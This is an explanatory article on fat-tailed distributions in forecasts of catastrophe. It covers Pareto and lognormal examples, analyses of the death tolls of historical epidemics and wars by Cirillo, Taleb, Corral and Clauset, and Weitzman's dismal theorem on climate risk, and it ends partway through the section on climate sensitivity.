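# Fat Tails in Forecasts of Catastrophe: How Averages, Medians and Pooled Estimates Can Understate Expected Harm

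## What a fat tail is and how it separates the mean from the median

A probability distribution has a fat tail when probabilities at its upper end fall so slowly, roughly as a power of the size, that extreme values largely determine the average. The economist Vilfredo Pareto found this pattern in the incomes of the rich. Researchers have since reported it, or something close to it, in city populations, earthquake sizes and war death tolls.

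The pattern matters for forecasts of catastrophe because a disaster can kill anywhere from ten people to a large share of humanity. When possible losses span that many orders of magnitude, a few unlikely outcomes can account for most of the expected harm. Panels and agencies often publish a median, a most likely toll, or the chance that losses pass some threshold instead. Any of these can greatly understate the expected harm. Statisticians, economists and philosophers disagree about how often that happens, and about how much the far tail should count when it does.

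### Basic terms

A probability distribution gives the possible values of an uncertain quantity, such as the lives or dollars lost in a disaster, and how likely each value is. The median is the loss that a disaster has an even chance of exceeding. The mean is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The mean is also the expected harm, though "expected" can mislead because the mean may be a value that hardly ever occurs.

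The survival function, S(x), gives the probability that the loss exceeds x. Its value at a particular threshold, such as the death of at least 10% of humanity, is an exceedance probability. The median is the loss at which S(x) equals one half. If the loss cannot be negative, the mean is the total area under the curve of S(x), because each successive unit of loss adds to the mean in proportion to the probability that the loss reaches it.

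The median depends on only one point of the curve, while the mean depends on all of it. If every loss in the worst 49% of cases became a thousand times larger, the median would not move. This stability is useful when the extreme values are errors, but when they are real possibilities, the median does not reflect their size.

### Thin tails and fat tails

Human height has a thin tail. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, compares the tallest and shortest men in the *Guinness Book of Records*, at 272 cm and 57 cm, and gets a ratio of 4.8. The same ratio for the populations of American towns and cities is at least 150,000, with 8 million people in New York and 52 in Duffield, Virginia. Econlife (2015) relays an example from the economist William Nordhaus in which women average 64 inches with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the mean) of 3 inches.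 A woman 11 feet tall would then be 23 standard deviations above the average, which is too unlikely to plan for.

Thin and fat tails differ in how fast the survival function, the probability of exceeding a given value, drops. On a bell curve, the chance of exceeding the mean by more than three standard deviations is 0.00135, and the chance of exceeding it by more than six is about one in a billion. Doubling the deviation divides the probability by more than a million, and the next doubling would divide it by far more. In contrast, Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, gives a hypothetical table of wealth in which one person in 62.5 has more than $1 million, one in 250 has more than $2 million, and one in 1,000 has more than $4 million. Each doubling of wealth divides the probability by four, no matter how high the starting level.

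A constant ratio of this sort is the mark of a power law:

S(x) = (m / x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss the law covers and α (alpha) is the tail exponent. Doubling the loss divides its exceedance probability by 2^α, so Taleb's table has an exponent of 2. A smaller exponent means a fatter tail. Few real quantities follow the formula over their whole range; it usually holds, if at all, only above some minimum size.

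Sources define the exponent differently, so their figures can't always be compared directly. Newman uses α for the exponent of the density, the curve that gives the relative likelihood of each exact size, so his figures are larger by 1 than the tail exponents used here. *The Gompertz-Zipf city size distribution and urban allometry* (2026) points out that other authors report 1/α.

Taleb also considers how a large total is likely to be split between two people. If the heights of two people picked at random add up to 4.1 metres, which is very unlikely, the most probable split is 2.05 metres each. If their wealth adds up to $36 million, the most probable split is roughly $35,999,000 and $1,000. A large total of a fat-tailed quantity comes mostly from its largest member, so a single disaster can do more damage than all the others on record combined. A new record loss can also be more than twice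 the previous one, which will not happen with height. Cooke, Nieboer and Misiewicz (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Distributions*, give the losses as $41.5 billion from Hurricane Andrew and $91 billion from the later Hurricane Katrina.

### A worked example: the Pareto distribution

The Pareto distribution is a power law that holds from its minimum upwards. The example here uses a minimum loss of 1 (a thousand deaths, say) and a tail exponent of 1.1, which is close to Newman's estimate for American fortunes above $600 million in 2003. This exponent is only an illustration, and the next section covers the evidence on the exponent for disasters.

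The survival function is S(x) = x^(−1.1). Setting it equal to one half gives a median of 2^(1/1.1), or about 1.9. The mean is the area under the curve. Between 0 and 1 that area is 1, because every loss is at least 1. Beyond 1 the area is 1/(α − 1), which is 10. The mean is therefore α/(α − 1) = 11, nearly six times the median. The chance that a loss exceeds the mean is 11^(−1.1), or about 7%, so about 93% of losses fall below it.

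Splitting the mean by size of loss shows where it comes from:

| Size of loss | Probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 92.1% | 2.3 |
| 10 to 100 | 7.3% | 1.8 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.58% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.046% | 1.1 |
| Above 10,000 | 0.004% | 4.4 |

A loss ten times larger is about twelve or thirteen times less likely, so its size almost offsets its lower probability. Losses above 10,000 occur in about one in 25,000 disasters but account for 40% of the mean.

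There is a general formula for the share of the expected total that belongs to the worst fraction p of outcomes. Those outcomes begin at the loss x for which x^(−α) = p, so x = p^(−1/α). The contribution to the mean from everything above x is the integral of each loss t times its density, αt^(−α−1), and it comes to

α/(α − 1) × x^(1−α).

Dividing by the mean, α/(α − 1), leaves x^(1−α) as the share. Putting in p^(−1/α) for x then gives

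share of the worst fraction p = p^(1 − 1/α).

For α = 1.1, the power is 1/11, and the worst 1% of outcomes account for 0.01^(1/11), or 66%, of the expected total. The formula applies only when α is above 1. Newman derives the same result in his own notation and finds that, at this exponent, the richest 20% of a population would hold about 86% of its wealth.

Expected shortfall is the average loss within a stated worst fraction of cases. In the example, the worst 1% of losses start at about 66 and average about 724, eleven times that threshold. The multiple is the same for any threshold. On a bell curve, by contrast, deviations that exceed four standard deviations average only slightly more than four. Taleb concludes that a fat-tailed quantity has no typical large deviation, so a planner who knows only that a loss has passed a high threshold still knows little about its size.

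All these results depend heavily on α. As α falls from 1.5 to 1.05, the median rises only from 1.6 to 1.9, while the mean rises from 3 to 21. Two forecasters could therefore nearly agree on the median harm and differ sevenfold on expected harm. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite.

Real losses have a ceiling, since no disaster can kill more people than are alive. If the ceiling in the example is 10,000, so that every worse outcome counts as 10,000, the mean drops from 11 to 7 and the median stays at 1.9. A ceiling makes the mean finite at any exponent, but the mean then depends partly on where the ceiling is.

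### A wide gap without a power law

A distribution's mean can lie far above its median even if its tail is not fat in the strict sense. The most common alternative to a fat-tailed distribution is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Newman, who warns against seeing power laws everywhere, gives the abundance of North American bird species as a probable lognormal, with counts that span more than five orders of magnitude.

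The mean of a lognormal distribution equals the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the variable's natural logarithm. Suppose the median loss is 1 and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of ten, so that about two thirds of outcomes lie between 0.1 and 10. Then σ is 2.3 and the mean is 14. About 87% of outcomes fall below the mean, and the worst 1% account for 49% of the expected total. The gap between mean and median is more than twice as wide as in the Pareto example. If one standard deviation instead corresponds to a factor of 1.2, the mean is less than 2% above the median.

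The Pareto has the heavier tail only very far out. A loss of more than a hundred times the median is likelier under this lognormal, at 2.3%, than under the Pareto, at 0.3%. At a million times the median, the Pareto gives the higher probability, about one in 8 million compared with one in a billion for the lognormal. A record of a few hundred disasters will seldom show which distribution is right. Taleb notes that lognormal data are not necessarily good news, as some people assume, because a lognormal with a large spread behaves much like a fat-tailed distribution. The gap between mean and median depends more on how widely losses are spread than on which type of distribution they follow.

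### Why averages of past losses tend to fall short

When losses have a fat tail, averaging the recorded losses instead of taking their median usually still underestimates the true mean.

Imagine many records, each of 100 independent losses from the Pareto example. Losses above 66 account for two thirds of the true mean, but each loss has only a 1% chance of being that large. In 37% of the records, no loss is that large, and the average loss in those records should be about 3.8, against a true mean of 11. Occasionally a record includes a loss in the thousands, and its average is far too high. Over endless repetitions, these rare overestimates exactly offset the common underestimates, so the sample mean is unbiased in the textbook sense as long as the true mean is finite, although Taleb calls it biased under fat tails. But we have only one historical record, and its average will probably be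 below the true mean.

When the exponent α is between 1 and 2, more data shrink the sample average's error only slowly and do not make underestimates rarer. The proportion of samples whose average lies below the true mean tends towards 1/α as the samples grow, which is 91% for α = 1.1. The typical error falls in proportion to n^(−(1 − 1/α)), where n is the number of observations. Halving it takes four times as much data with thin tails, but 2^11, or 2,048, times as much with α = 1.1.

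Taleb has calculated how many observations various distributions need for their average to be as precise as the average of 30 observations from a bell curve. One-sided distributions with a tail exponent of 1.5 need 737. At 1.25 they need about 1.9 million, and at 1.125 about 190 trillion. No archive of wars or epidemics will reach either of the last two figures. At exponents of 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean for the averages to approach. Newman's own fit to the intensity of wars falls in that range. He explains that any finite set of data still has an average, but that it can vary enormously from one set to the next.

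Taleb proposes estimating the exponent and calculating the mean from it. The estimate uses every observation, including the moderate losses, so the method can account for losses larger than any yet observed. This is an improvement, but its precision is easy to overrate. By Newman's formula, the standard error of the exponent is α/√n, which is 0.11 for 100 losses and a true value of 1.1. The mean is 5.8 if the exponent is one standard error higher, at 1.21, and infinite if it is one standard error lower, at 0.99. The calculation also assumes that the power law continues beyond the largest recorded loss, which the data cannot confirm.

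### Severe losses, unlikely events and uncertain probabilities

People use "tail risk" to mean a fat tail in severity, a small probability of one fixed event, or wide uncertainty about such a probability. Each can put the mean far above the median, but for a different reason.

A fat tail in severity concerns how many people a war or epidemic will kill, given that it has begun or that the forecaster assumes it will. The Pareto and lognormal examples describe this case, and the forecast is a whole survival function.

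Extinction is different because its death toll is fixed. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that all 8 billion people die, and that otherwise nobody does. The median number of deaths is zero and the expected number is 8 million, but a fat tail doesn't cause this gap. There are only two possible outcomes, and Taleb ranks two-outcome distributions among the thinnest-tailed, just above a quantity that never varies. To calculate the expected harm, a forecaster needs only the probability of extinction and doesn't have to extrapolate a tail.

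Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, list fat tails and "systemic ruin" in the same column when contrasting two types of risk. They argue that total and irreversible destruction is an effectively infinite harm, and that small risks of it add up with repeated exposure: a one in 10,000 risk, taken 10,000 times, has a 63% chance of happening at least once. This argument rests on the value assigned to one outcome and on repeated exposure, so it would be just as strong if all smaller losses had a thin tail.

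The probability itself may also be uncertain. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot have a fat tail in the way that a loss can. Taleb makes the related point that the scores used to measure forecasters' accuracy are bounded, while the losses from the same events may not be. Even between 0 and 1, though, estimates of a small probability can be very skewed. Suppose nine analysts estimate the chance of some catastrophe. One answers 0.001%, two answer 0.01%, three 0.1%, two 1% and one 10%. The median is 0.1%. The mean is 1.4%, almost fourteen times as high, and the single answer of 10% accounts for about four fifths of it.

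Someone who thinks each of the nine is equally likely to be right should use 1.4%, because the overall chance of an event is the average of its chances under the rival views, weighted by their credibility. The same holds when the rival views are models or parameter values. Doubt about which of these is right is called structural uncertainty, and it can also fatten the tail of a forecast of losses. Whether the members of a real panel deserve equal credence cannot be determined from the arithmetic above, and is a question about pooling, the combination of several forecasts into one.

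Because a probability cannot exceed 100%, one analyst's opinion can raise the mean only so far. If the most alarmed of the nine analysts had called the catastrophe certain, the mean would have risen to 11.4%, the most that one analyst could have raised it. An average of losses has no such limit unless the possible losses have a ceiling low enough to matter.

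## What the record of wars and pandemics shows about the largest losses

The longest records of mass death are of epidemics and wars. Most researchers who fit power laws to them get a tail exponent α below 1, which makes the mean infinite unless losses have an upper limit. They disagree about whether a power law is the right curve, and about whether even these records are long enough to give a meaningful mean.

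### Death tolls from 72 epidemics

For *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb collected death tolls for 72 epidemics that killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million, about 64 times as high. The Black Death, at 137.5 million, accounts for almost two fifths of the deaths, and the four deadliest epidemics together account for about four fifths.

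If the true mean were finite, the largest event's share of the total would shrink towards zero as the record grew. Cirillo and Taleb plot this share and see no such decline. To estimate α they use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and rare large values. In this theory, for a large class of distributions, losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow a family of curves called the generalized Pareto, however the smaller losses are distributed. Each curve has a scale parameter and a shape parameter, and if the tail is fat, the curve approaches a power law further out. An analyst can so fit a curve to the large events alone and calculate α from its shape parameter.

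Cirillo and Taleb set the threshold at about 200,000 deaths, which leaves 25 epidemics, and estimate α at 0.62. The uncertainty is large. They report 1/α as 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, so values of α from 0.47 to 0.91 lie within one standard error, and some above 1 lie within two. They concede that more data might make the mean finite, but based on their plots, they treat it as infinite before allowing for a ceiling on deaths.

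### How a ceiling makes the mean finite

Cirillo and Taleb build the ceiling on deaths into the calculation in four steps.

1. They set a lower limit L and an upper limit H for the death toll Y. H is the world population, 7.7 billion.
2. They convert each toll to a new value, Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]. This hardly changes the recorded tolls: the Black Death goes from 137.5 million to 138.7 million. But a toll of half the world's population would become about 5.3 billion, a toll of 99% would become about 35 billion, and the death of everyone would become infinity.
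3. They fit the generalized Pareto curve to the converted values. These have no upper limit, so an exponent below 1 no longer contradicts anything.
4. They convert the fitted curve back into deaths and calculate its mean, which is finite because no toll can now exceed H.

For epidemics above the threshold, this "shadow mean" is 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. Using it raises the mean for all 72 epidemics from 4.9 million to 7 million. On these figures, the plain average understates expected deaths by about 30%, an error much smaller than the gap between the average and the median.

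Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, objects that the conversion is arbitrary. Every converted value far above the world population corresponds to a toll close to the whole population, so the method concentrates probability there. A simplified version that counts every value above 8 billion as exactly 8 billion shows the effect. By Corral's formula, about one in 700 epidemics above the threshold would then kill everyone, and those epidemics would account for more than 11 million of the mean of 29.9 million deaths.

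Corral keeps α at 0.62 and changes only the assumption about the largest epidemics:

| Assumption about the largest epidemics | Mean toll above 200,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| Exponential decline sets in around 80 million deaths | 2.7 million |
| Exponential decline sets in around 4 billion | 12.5 million |
| Power law stops at 8 billion | 18.3 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb's conversion | 26.5 million |
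| All values above 8 billion count as 8 billion | 29.9 million |
| Recorded average | 14.0 million |

These means are more useful for showing how widely the results vary than as rival estimates. Corral's figure for Cirillo and Taleb's conversion differs from theirs because he starts a plain power law at 200,000 deaths instead of refitting the curve to the data. His power law predicts fewer than one epidemic of 58 million deaths or more among 25, but the record has three. The lowest mean also assumes a decline that begins below the toll of the Black Death, which is hard to justify.

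The spread is still a serious problem for anyone who wants a single expected toll. If the power law stops at 8 billion, epidemics no deadlier than the Black Death contribute only about 3.6 million of the mean of 18.3 million. The rest comes from epidemics larger than any on record. Corral calculates that most of his curves are nearly identical up to about a billion deaths, and that a record of 72 epidemics has only about a 1% chance of including one that large. He concludes that calculating the mean is pointless and that risk assessors should rely on other measures. That goes too far for a decision that depends on expected deaths, because leaving out the tail also requires an assumption about it. But anyone who reports a shadow mean needs to state the assumed ceiling and the shape of the curve near it.

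### Is the tail of epidemics a power law?

Corral (2020) had earlier reanalysed the same 72 epidemics in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* and found that a lognormal distribution fits them at least as well. When he ran Cirillo and Taleb's tests on simulated lognormal records of 72 events, the results looked just like those for the real record. Because a lognormal has a finite mean, the largest event's share of the total should shrink towards zero as events are added, but 72 events are too few for the decline to show.

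The estimate of α also depends on the threshold. When Corral fits a plain power law to epidemics with more than 33,000 deaths, he gets 0.34. Above 360,000 deaths he gets 0.45, and at the highest thresholds α exceeds 1. A lognormal produces a steady rise like this, whereas a true power law would give roughly the same exponent at every threshold. For the 21 largest epidemics alone, the lognormal does not fit significantly better than the power law. But it also does not fit significantly better for the largest events in the simulated records, which are lognormal by construction, so the data are not enough to tell which curve is right.

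The average of past tolls can understate the expected toll even if the tail is lognormal rather than a power law. Corral estimates the expected total deaths from an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The 18 recorded epidemics of that size killed an average of 21 million. His fitted lognormal gives 109 million, and a power law with α below 1 and no upper limit gives an infinite expected toll. The lognormal has no upper limit either, and Corral himself thinks its figure looks exaggerated.

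Corral also gives a theoretical reason to expect a power law. In the simplest model of contagion, each infected person infects R others on average. Outbreaks die out quickly if R is below 1 and may grow without limit if it is above 1. When R is exactly 1, the total number of infections follows a power law with α = 1/2. Societies respond to a large epidemic with measures that push R down towards 1, so real epidemics may spend much of their course with R near 1. More realistic models can give other exponents.

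Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a larger and more recent record of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, 182 of them with known durations and death tolls. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments had changed how epidemics end. They measured intensity, the deaths per year as a share of the world population, rather than total deaths, partly because intensity has no fixed upper limit and so they did not have to assume one. The generalized Pareto curve fits intensities across almost four orders of magnitude, with α at about 0.71. Adding random errors of up to 50% to each recorded intensity hardly changed the fit.

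An exponent for intensity does not give an expected death toll, because a mild epidemic that lasts decades can kill as many people as a severe one that lasts a year. Marani and colleagues calculate how often an epidemic of a given intensity should recur. They find that the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, so they let that rate change and keep the distribution of intensities fixed. At the rate of outbreaks at the time, an epidemic as intense as the influenza of 1918 to 1920 had an expected recurrence time of 91 years. At the rate between 2000 and 2019, the recurrence time is 400 years (95% interval 332 to 489). It would fall to 127 years if new diseases emerged three times as often, which Marani and colleagues consider possible within decades.

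Their best-known result is a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in one's lifetime. That figure is for a pandemic eight times as intense as the one recorded by mid-2021, to allow for the deaths that lockdowns and other measures prevented. They put the recurrence time for the recorded intensity at 59 years, which by the same formula makes the lifetime chance about 82%. Both definitions of "like COVID-19" are defensible, but the second more than doubles the estimated chance. The notes to *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021), the study's data release, also mention a coding error whose correction changed the estimated probabilities.

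### Wars

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, began the statistical study of war sizes in the mid-twentieth century. He examined interstate wars between 1820 and 1945 and concluded that their sizes follow a power law and that they start at random, with the same chance of a new war every year.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested both claims on 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003. Battle deaths ranged from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. A power law plausibly fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths. Clauset reports an exponent of 1.53 for the density, which corresponds to an α of 0.53. The starting dates are consistent with a constant rate of about one new war every two years.

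Cirillo and Taleb developed their method for handling the ceiling in a study of wars, five years before they applied it to epidemics. The study, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), analysed 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths, including civilians. It also counted mass killings by dictatorships such as Stalin's. They estimate α at about 0.67 for the original tolls and 0.63 after scaling each toll up to the 2015 world population. Among conflicts with more than 145,000 scaled deaths, the shadow mean is 36.9 million and the recorded average is 17.7 million, a ratio of 2.1. The ratio is 2.9 with a threshold of 50,000 and 1.85 with a threshold of a million.

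Corral's objection applies here too, because the conversion is the same. Cirillo and Taleb show that the level of the ceiling matters little, since raising it from 7.2 billion to 9 billion people increases the mean only to 40.4 million. But they do not vary the shape of the curve near the ceiling, which accounted for most of the difference in Corral's comparison.

In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the fat tail. They took yearly battle deaths from 321 conflicts between 1946 and 2008 and divided each year's deaths by those of the year before. In civil wars, for which they had enough data, a tenfold or hundredfold rise was about as likely as an equally large fall, and they found no significant difference in interstate wars. Because these changes multiply, a few wars grow enormous while most stay small. A simulation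 based on the changes reproduced the sizes of civil wars and, once the researchers raised the simulated intensity of fighting, the sizes of interstate wars since 1823. Simulations without escalation produced too few large wars.

They also found that civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, while interstate wars can still escalate. The size of a typical war is therefore a poor guide to the size of the worst ones. The median interstate war since 1823 caused 7,900 battle deaths, about one two-thousandth of the number in the Second World War.

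### The dispute over whether large wars have become rarer

No war since 1945 has approached the Second World War in size. The psychologist Steven Pinker and others regard this "long peace" as part of a lasting decline in violence. Cirillo and Taleb, and separately Clauset, reply that such periods would occur even if wars kept starting at a constant rate and their sizes had a fat tail. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller also argued against a decline, in his book *Only the Dead* (2019).

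Clauset examined wars with more than 26,625 battle deaths, the largest quarter of the 95 wars in the record. They began on average once every 6.2 years between 1823 and 1939, and once every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. To simulate other histories, he kept the starting dates of all 95 wars, gave each war a size drawn at random from the record, and repeated this many times. A peace at least as long and as calm as the one after 1940 appeared in 62% of the simulated histories, and a run of large wars like that of 1914 to 1939 appeared in 11%. The post-war pattern would have to last about another 100 years to become statistically significant.

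Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar result from the gaps between conflicts. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people began 93 years apart on average, with a typical deviation of 114 years from that average. Cirillo writes in a chapter of the review *Forecasting* (2020) that a few decades of relative peace therefore mean nothing statistically.

These results undermine the claim that the post-war record proves a decline in the risk of war, but they don't show that the risk has stayed the same. Large wars have begun half as often since 1940, and by Clauset's calculation even a real halving would take a century or more to confirm. He accepts that the rate may have changed, though not dramatically. Cirillo and Taleb are less consistent, writing at one point that the data neither support nor contradict a structural change and at another that humanity over the past 500 years has been "as violent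 as usual". A case for decline could still rest on evidence about the causes of war, which neither study examines.

The disagreement is partly over what to measure. Pinker counts deaths as a share of the world population, which makes older wars look larger. Clauset objects that this assumes a war in Yemen should become more violent when Canada's population grows. Yet the share is the natural measure of one person's risk of dying in a war, and the absolute number that of total harm. Cirillo and Taleb find no trend using either measure.

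Expected deaths from large wars depend more on how large the wars could be than on how often they occur. Halving their frequency halves the expected deaths, but in Corral's analysis of epidemics, different assumptions about the largest ones changed the mean elevenfold.

### From past disasters to future ones

Many of the old death tolls are little more than guesses. Cirillo and Taleb cite estimates of anywhere from 8 million to 36 million deaths for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, and they think their middle figure of 13 million could be ten times too high. Historians also group a century or more of separate campaigns into single events such as the Mongol invasions, which makes the largest conflicts of the past look larger. Death tolls for recent events also depend on which deaths are counted. The Second World War has 16.6 million deaths in Clauset's data, which cover only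 battle deaths, and 73 million in Cirillo and Taleb's.

Cirillo and Taleb test whether such errors affect their estimates. For epidemics, they changed every toll at random by up to 20%, and in a separate test they removed up to seven events at random. α stayed below 1 in both tests. But 20% is a small error for the influenza of 1918, whose toll ranges from 17 million to 100 million in their table. They do report that using the lower or upper estimates leads to the same conclusions. Removing events at random also cannot correct for systematic gaps in the list. The Black Death is the only epidemic on it that began between 736 and 1484, and Corral names ten missing Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people. The list includes COVID-19 with 133,500 deaths, which is below the threshold for the fit. By mid-2021, the count that Marani and colleagues used had passed 3.5 million.

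Population growth poses a harder problem. The Black Death killed about 35% of the people then alive, equivalent to 2.7 billion today. Scaling every epidemic on the list to today's population raises the average toll from 4.9 million to about 85 million, with two plagues, the Black Death and the sixth-century plague of Justinian, accounting for four fifths of it. This changes the average far more than replacing the recorded average with the shadow mean does. Corral finds that scaling hardly affects α, so the fit cannot show which of the two averages to use. He doubts that deaths grow in proportion to world population, and he expects modern containment to work better than medieval measures did. Cirillo and Taleb, by contrast, stress that wars could now be more destructive, because a modern war could spread across the world and involve weapons able to destroy humanity, whereas a Roman war could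 not reach the Americas or Australia.

The record is most useful for disasters of a size that has already occurred. Clauset estimates a 43% chance of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War in any 100-year period, if the process that produces wars stays the same. The estimate depends heavily on one war, but it doesn't require extrapolating beyond the data. The record also supports the view that a handful of events cause most of the deaths, since this holds under both the power law and the lognormal. It gives good reason to suspect that a plain average of past tolls is too low, but it cannot show by how much.

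Extinction lies far outside the range of the data. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, no conflict has killed more than 19%, and no epidemic has killed more than about 35%. A power law with an α of 0.63, extended to the whole population, would mean that about one in nine wars that kill 3% of humanity go on to kill everyone. With an α of 1.5, the figure would be about one in 190. No observation can help choose between these figures, or show that the same curve applies to both a world war and extinction. Corral argues that a single curve probably does not apply at both scales for epidemics, because in standard models of contagion an outbreak's size grows more slowly than the population it spreads through.

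Some researchers still extrapolate this far. In a conference abstract from early 2021, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity should now recur in less than 12,000 years on average, if a vaccine or treatment takes a year to arrive. A pandemic would have to be almost 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza, the most extreme event in their data, to kill half the population within a year. The main text of the published paper does not include the estimate. Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, has derived probabilities of extinction from war using models fitted to conflict data.

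The historical record also contains little evidence about new causes of death. Nuclear weapons existed for only about the last 70 of the 2,000 years in Cirillo and Taleb's war data, and no epidemic on their list came from a pathogen engineered to spread. A curve fitted to such data describes the mix of causes behind past events. If a new cause can kill more people than any of those, forecasters have to estimate its probability from evidence about that cause, such as the number of weapons, how they might be used and the effects of their use.

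## How uncertainty about the model makes tails fatter

A forecast can have a fat tail even when the process behind it is thin-tailed, because the forecaster does not know how widely the outcomes are spread. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this kind of structural uncertainty can outweigh everything else in an economic analysis of climate change. In his model, it makes the expected loss infinite, and no finite amount of data changes that. Other economists have good reasons to reject the infinite result, but much of his argument doesn't depend on it.

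### From a bell curve to a fat tail

Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve centred on zero, and its standard deviation is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The chance of a value above 9 is about one in 1,500, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the standard deviation is 3. With a single bell curve of the same overall variance, the chance would be about one in 35,000. Uncertainty about the standard deviation therefore makes a value above 9 more than twenty times as likely, even though neither of the two possible curves has a fat tail.

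Mixing two candidate standard deviations doesn't produce a power law, because far enough into the tail the mixture falls as fast as the wider curve. A power law arises only if the possible standard deviations have no upper limit and large ones don't become unlikely too quickly. Weitzman derives a power law in four steps.

1. Let C be average consumption about two centuries from now, net of all damage from climate change, as a multiple of today's. Its natural logarithm, y, follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and an unknown standard deviation s.
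2. Before seeing any data, the forecaster gives each value of s a weight proportional to s^(−k), where k is a positive number. Weitzman chooses this form because a conclusion should not depend on the units of measurement.
3. The forecaster then sees n independent values of y and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. (In the climate application, each "observation" loosely stands for one scientific or economic study.) A very large s makes the data improbable, but only in proportion to s^(−n). The weight left on large values of s therefore falls as s^(−(n+k)).
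4. To forecast the next value of y, the forecaster averages the bell curves over all values of s. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails. Its tail exponent is n + k − 1.

With ten observations and k = 1, the exponent is 10, so the tail is not especially fat. Still, a fall of four estimated standard deviations below the mean has a chance of about one in 800, compared with one in 32,000 if the estimate of s were exactly right. For a fall of ten standard deviations, the chance is about one in 1.3 million, compared with one in 10^23. More observations reduce the ratio between the two chances at any given distance below the mean, but for any finite number of observations, the ratio grows without limit as the distance increases.

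The result also holds for starting curves other than the bell curve, even ones that would rule out unlimited losses if s were known. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, credits this general result to a 1999 dissertation by Michael Schwarz.

### The dismal theorem

A fat tail in y makes the expected loss infinite only under some assumptions about how bad very low consumption is. Economists usually measure welfare with a utility function, in which an extra unit of consumption is worth more to the poor than to the rich. In the most common version, the value of an extra unit, or marginal utility, is C^(−η), where η is called relative risk aversion. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much, and this value grows without limit as consumption nears zero. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*,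 puts the usual range for η at 1.5 to 4.

Because C is e^y, marginal utility is e^(−ηy), which rises exponentially as y falls, while the probability falls only as a power of |y|. In the example with ten observations, if η = 2, moving from y = −10 to y = −20 reduces the relative likelihood by a factor of about 2,000 but raises marginal utility by a factor of almost 500 million. This imbalance grows as y falls further, so expected marginal utility is infinite. If s were known, expected marginal utility would have the finite value e^(−ημ + η²s²/2).

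Weitzman calls this result the dismal theorem. In Millner's restatement it rests on four assumptions:

- Relative risk aversion stays above zero as consumption approaches zero.
- The logarithm of future consumption has a distribution of known shape and location but unknown scale.
- The initial weight on each scale s is proportional to s^(−k).
- The forecaster has a finite number of independent observations.

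According to the theorem, society would give up an unlimited amount of present consumption for one extra guaranteed unit in the future. When η is above 1 and the starting curve is a bell curve, expected utility is also minus infinity.

### A floor under consumption

At y = −20, consumption would be about two billionths of today's level, and everyone would have died long before it fell that far. Weitzman therefore sets a minimum level of consumption, D, at which life or civilisation ends. He derives D from a parameter λ that resembles the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. For example, if a person would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 risk of dying, the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

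For an individual, Weitzman puts this value at very roughly 100 times annual consumption. For civilisation, or life on Earth, he thinks λ should be much higher. The floor is

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1)).

With η = 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption when λ is 100 and about 0.1% when λ is 1,000. With this floor, expected marginal utility is finite, but it grows without bound as λ goes to infinity. The formal version of the theorem is about this limit.

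In one of Weitzman's examples, λ is 1,000, η is 2 and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. Society would give up about 83% of its consumption to remove that chance. The same calculation gives 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if λ is 10,000, and Weitzman doubts that anyone can know λ to better than a factor of ten. The example has only two outcomes, so these percentages reflect the value placed on survival, not the shape of a tail. The tail matters because it determines how likely consumption is to fall near the floor.

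Weitzman also uses the floor to answer anyone who proposes to remove the infinity with a cut-off. For a fixed λ, enough data will bring the answer close to its true value, but the amount needed depends on λ, and a critic can always ask what would happen if λ were larger.

### Climate sensitivity

Weitzman's main example is climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in average surface temperature after a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C, and said it could not exclude substantially higher values.

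Weitzman found that, across the 22 studies behind this statement, the temperature with only a 5% chance of being exceeded averaged 7°C. From the shape of the studies' upper tails, he judged the chance of a sensitivity above 10°C to be about 1%.

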